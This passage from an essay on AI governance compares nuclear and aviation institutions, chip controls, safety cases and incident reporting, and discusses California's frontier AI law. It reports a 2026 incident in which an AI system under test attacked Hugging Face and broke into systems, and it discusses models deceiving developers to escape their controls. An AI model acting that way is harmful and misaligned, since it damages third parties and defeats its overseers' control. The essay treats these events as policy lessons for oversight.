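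The companies acted within weeks, but they can reverse nearly everything they did, and by early October none of the government responses described here had turned the lessons of July into law. It is too early to call this a failure, since Congress took less than a year to act after Elixir Sulfanilamide and more than two years after the Grand Canyon collision. But AI is becoming much more powerful while governments deliberate, which was not true of poisonous medicines or airliners.

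The Hugging Face attack was a better warning shot than most. It was sudden, it came before any catastrophe, and the developer itself confirmed that its AI was responsible. Its main weakness as a warning is that it made work for a technology company but had no effect on most people outside the industry, so it is much easier to forget than the poisoning of children by a medicine.

### Borrowing institutions from other industries

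Many proposals for governing AI copy institutions that deal with older dangers, especially nuclear ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works of this kind. Some examine the first years of the atomic bomb, and others cover international agencies, domestic safety rules, or strategy between rival powers.

The most popular and most criticised model for governing AI is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Inspectors can measure uranium, but anyone can copy software, and private companies control most AI development. Governments also do not agree about the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Some researchers therefore suggest controlling the advanced computer chips that companies need to train large AI models. Chips are physical objects that few factories make, but they give off no radiation to reveal where they are, and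 controlling them does not stop people from copying a finished model.

Hatz argues that a comparison between two technologies can be useful even when they differ. It can supply ideas such as deterrence, warn against past mistakes, or make a bold proposal easier to discuss. For example, in 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the plan seemed designed to preserve the American lead, and a country behind in AI could object to a similar plan for the same reason. This is a good reason to study history, but it is less useful to an official who must choose between comparisons that point in different directions.

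Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better comparison for AI accidents than nuclear weapons. A country with unsafe reactors suffers most of the harm itself, so it has a reason to regulate them, and countries do not compete by lowering safety standards. The break-ins of 2026 weaken this argument. An agent connected to the internet can damage a company in any country, while its developer suffers only part of the harm.

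Proposals for domestic safety regulation have closer precedents. Several works that Hatz reviewed propose requiring developers to show that their risks stay below a limit fixed in advance, as builders of reactors and aircraft must. An AI developer asked to prove that a catastrophe is less likely than one in a million has no long record of accidents to calculate from, and would have to invent most of the numbers. The requirement could still be useful, because developers who couldn't make a convincing case would have to wait. But it would then act as a ban on the strongest systems, and its supporters should defend it as a ban.

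Incident reporting is easier to transfer to AI because nobody has to predict a catastrophe to record a failure. Anthropic's badly configured tests went back to April 2026. If someone had noticed the first break-in and told other developers, OpenAI might have checked its own tests before July, just as United's warning could have saved TWA Flight 514. Confidential reporting, like the system NASA runs for pilots, would encourage staff to come forward. AI companies, like the nuclear companies that founded INPO, also stand to suffer from one another's disasters.

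An investigator also needs the right to see the evidence. The NTSB has that right by law, but METR has no legal power to demand anything from a company. Someone must also decide beforehand what counts as an incident, and one proposal in Hatz's review recommends that developers do this.

California's law on frontier AI grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes wrote at the governor's request after he vetoed a stricter bill. The report argued that policy should draw on models, experiments and history as well as on harms that have already happened, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. It recommended more openness, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, so that the state would have better evidence if it later needed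 stronger rules. It did not recommend holding back new systems until someone proved them safe. Its proposals are a weak form of precaution, but a sensible one, because they impose little burden and would be useful whichever side turned out to be right about superintelligence.

But the Act defines a reportable incident narrowly. A developer that loses control of a model must report it if this kills or injures someone. If nobody is hurt, the developer generally has to report only if the model deceived it to escape its controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and did so in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and happened during a test, so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had no duty under this law to report it.
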